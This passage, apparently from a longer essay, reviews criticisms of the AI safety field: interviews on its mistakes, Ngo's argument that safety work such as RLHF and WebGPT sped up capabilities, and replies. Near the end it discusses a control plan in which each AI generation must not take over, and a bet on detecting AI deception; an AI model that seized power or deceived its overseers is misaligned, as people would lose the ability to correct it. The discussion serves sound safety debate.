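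A third group, including supporters of agent foundations, found new reasons for doing the same work. This response is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because a researcher who sincerely found a better reason would publish much the same essay as one who was afraid of losing their salary.

### What insiders called mistakes

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 people who worked in AI safety and asked what the field had got wrong. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports how many raised each complaint. The counts are minimums, since not every topic came up in every interview.

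Nine thought the field had relied too much on long theoretical arguments. Jamie Bernardi said that people had expected a reinforcement learner that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, while the leading AI of 2023 owed its abilities mostly to huge amounts of data. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying that they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That is a good defence of MIRI's 2014 agenda, but it is weaker for later theoretical work, and Hubinger thought that experiments were now clearly the best work.

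Eight people said the field was too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic existed, though worry about AI safety had helped to inspire all three. Daniel Filan said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong. Three people said the field had dismissed governments and the public for too long. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, attributed this to motivated reasoning by technical people who wanted the solution to be the kind of work they enjoyed.

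The interviewees also disagreed with each other. Several thought some campaigners were too extreme, while David Krueger thought the field was too timid about saying that AI might take over. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but McLean could not get an interview with anyone there, so the complaints about theory went largely unanswered by their targets.

After 2016, many people expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, because that was the exciting result at the time. By 2023, they expected it to resemble a language model, and Filan warned that they might be making the same mistake again.

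### Ngo's charge

Ngo, one of the 17, complained even then that AI safety was too much about gaining money and influence. In *What just happened?*, Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, develops this into a much harsher accusation. He argues that safety researchers did a large share of the work that made AI more capable, and that their justifications were flexible enough to permit almost anything.

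His main example is ChatGPT. Christiano and others worked on RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. Amodei argued that safety research needed stronger language models, and led the effort to scale up GPT-3. John Schulman and colleagues then built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting this as alignment work, with roughly the argument that a model that can look things up will be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with InstructGPT's training methods. ChatGPT's success drew many billions of dollars into AI.

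Each justification depends on a piece of work helping some later work, which will then help alignment. If an argument has three such links, and each has a 70% chance of holding, the whole argument has a 34% chance of holding. But the more capable model exists as soon as somebody finishes the first step.

People also argued that someone else would build these systems anyway. Ngo replies that the "someone else" was often another group of safety researchers with the same excuse. DeepMind's first large language model came from a project that Geoffrey Irving helped start after leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic presented Claude's predecessor as a way to study alignment.

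Ngo argues that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened if progress had been slower, and he doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. Because of this uncertainty, he says, people pick whichever story suits them, and money and status affect their choice. He includes himself. While writing the essay, he found that he had once downvoted a post critical of the AI companies, apparently because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

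### Replies to Ngo

The best reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI. Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made things worse, he should change what he does. But he thought Ngo had listed the costs and simply assumed the benefits were close to zero. Marks thought earlier safety work was partly why models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and why they reason in text that people can read. He added that misbehaviour makes a product worse, so any successful alignment research will also make AI more commercially valuable.

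Ngo answered that he couldn't settle the overall balance because that would require the kind of guess he distrusts. His answer is consistent, but it means he criticizes how people reasoned without estimating the harm. Another commenter, Tom, made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He said that many researchers had promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and that they may have failed at this even if they did some good in other ways, such as putting careful people in positions of power.

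One recollection slightly supports the view that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time. A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised one of its early papers on the method. Yudkowsky explained that he had been pleased to see researchers realise that the method would break down under pressure, and then measure how much. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet. The case for WebGPT looks weaker. A researcher who was at OpenAI then remembers telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously poor. Both accounts are recollections, which are weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

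One reader pointed out that Ngo had won plenty of approval for his criticism, so he might be following incentives too. Suspicion about motives can discredit anybody, so it can't replace checking the argument. Ngo had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Ngo withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

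### Why dependence was hard to see

Many of the assumptions were never written down. Ngo complains that Amodei did not publicly discuss an intention for Anthropic to stay behind the frontier of capabilities, so supporters had no public statement to cite when the company began to push the frontier forward. He proposes that individuals state the beliefs their decisions depend on, and later either admit that a belief has failed or say openly that their reasons have changed. This is close to Dewar's method, except that each assumption is tied to a named person. The 2024 plan shows how hard this is, since its author set out the assumptions clearly only in retrospect.

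Career and funding pressures made it harder to look for the answers. Jan Kulveit says that in early 2023 his research group in Prague discussed letting language models write out their thinking, and building software to help them act as agents. The group thought publishing these ideas would speed up AI, so they worked on other things. They got almost no credit for this, and for some years had trouble raising money and keeping people. Someone who never joins a leading company gets none of the public attention that goes to someone who joins and then resigns in protest.

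Kulveit doubts that many people knowingly trade safety for a salary. He thinks their beliefs shift instead, until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. If so, asking people whether their plan still makes sense won't reveal much, because they will sincerely say yes.

There was also no agreed test for when to abandon a plan. Marks described a plan in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. Each generation must not take over, and it must be useful enough for the safety work on its successor. Ngo objected that the condition of not taking over gives no warning, since a plan can meet it every year until the year it fails. He suggested asking whether an AI gains more power for itself than people gain by using it. That would be hard to measure, but a plan could fail this test while there was still time to respond.

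In the same discussion, a commenter offered to bet $90 against $10 that people will look back on today's methods as nowhere near able to detect deception in AI reliably. The forecast is clear, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt would judge it in thirty years, which is too late to help anyone choose what to work on now.
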